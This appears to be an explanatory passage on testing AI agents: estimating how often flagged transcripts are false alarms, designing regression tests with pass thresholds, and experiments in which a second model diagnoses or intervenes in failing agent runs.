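When a behavior is rare, most of the runs a search flags may be false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain the behavior, and the searching model flags 90% of these and 2% of the others. It will return 90 real cases and 198 false ones. Before reporting a frequency, someone has to read a sample of the flagged runs to estimate how many are real, and a sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many cases the search missed.

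### From a diagnosis to a regression test

A regression test checks that a fault hasn't come back after a change to the software. Huo and colleagues observe that developers who inspect agents' transcripts rarely turn what they find into automated tests. A regression test for an agent also has to specify a minimum success rate and run the agent enough times to check it.

Suppose a developer wants to be confident that an agent now succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the true rate were only 90%, the agent would pass 29 runs in a row about 5% of the time (0.9^29). Requiring 29 successes out of 29 therefore rejects an agent at that level about 95% of the time. But this rule also rejects many good agents. Allowing a few failures in a longer test reduces that problem:

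| Rule | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 5% | 56% |
| At least 45 of 46 | 5% | 77% |
| At least 59 of 61 | 5% | 88% |

For a required rate of 99%, the strict rule would need 299 successes in a row.

Starting the test from a saved state shortens these runs. For the late-delivery task, a developer could restore the shop after the last refund and check only the email, which takes two steps instead of 44. The test should check for the information the customer must receive, not the exact wording, since many different emails would be correct. But an agent with a new model or prompt might never reach that state, so the developer also needs some runs of the whole task. Testing reworded requests and similar tasks can show whether the fix works beyond the original case.

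### Whether diagnosis improves later runs

The improvements of 32 to 51 points in Canale and Soulis's experiment show that a model can often rescue a failed run after reading it. Diagnosis may be able to do more than this, because the experiment allowed only one replacement action and no advice to the agent. But the agents were small models in one simulated shop, and the diagnosing model was told that the run had failed.

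Preventing a failure during a run can be harder than diagnosing it afterwards. In a second experiment, models watched the same runs live and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of the failing runs by 31 points, compared with 45 when it diagnosed them afterwards. It often intervened too early, making the agent read a document but leaving the later decision to the agent. The three other models tested both ways did about as well live as afterwards. In controlled comparisons on everyday coding, advice from Nanda and colleagues' second model brought only small improvements for agents at Meta.

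The clearest improvement in later runs came from changing an agent's program. GPT-4.1 had been loading all the welds at once, so Ajenifujah and colleagues turned off parallel tool calls, which forced the model to make one call per turn. It then answered 60 of 60 questions correctly, compared with 25 of 60 under the default setting. This is strong evidence that its true success rate on those six tasks is above 95%. The fix may not help other models much, since the three Claude models in the main test had answered every question correctly without it. It could also raise costs on longer tasks, because one call per turn means more turns.
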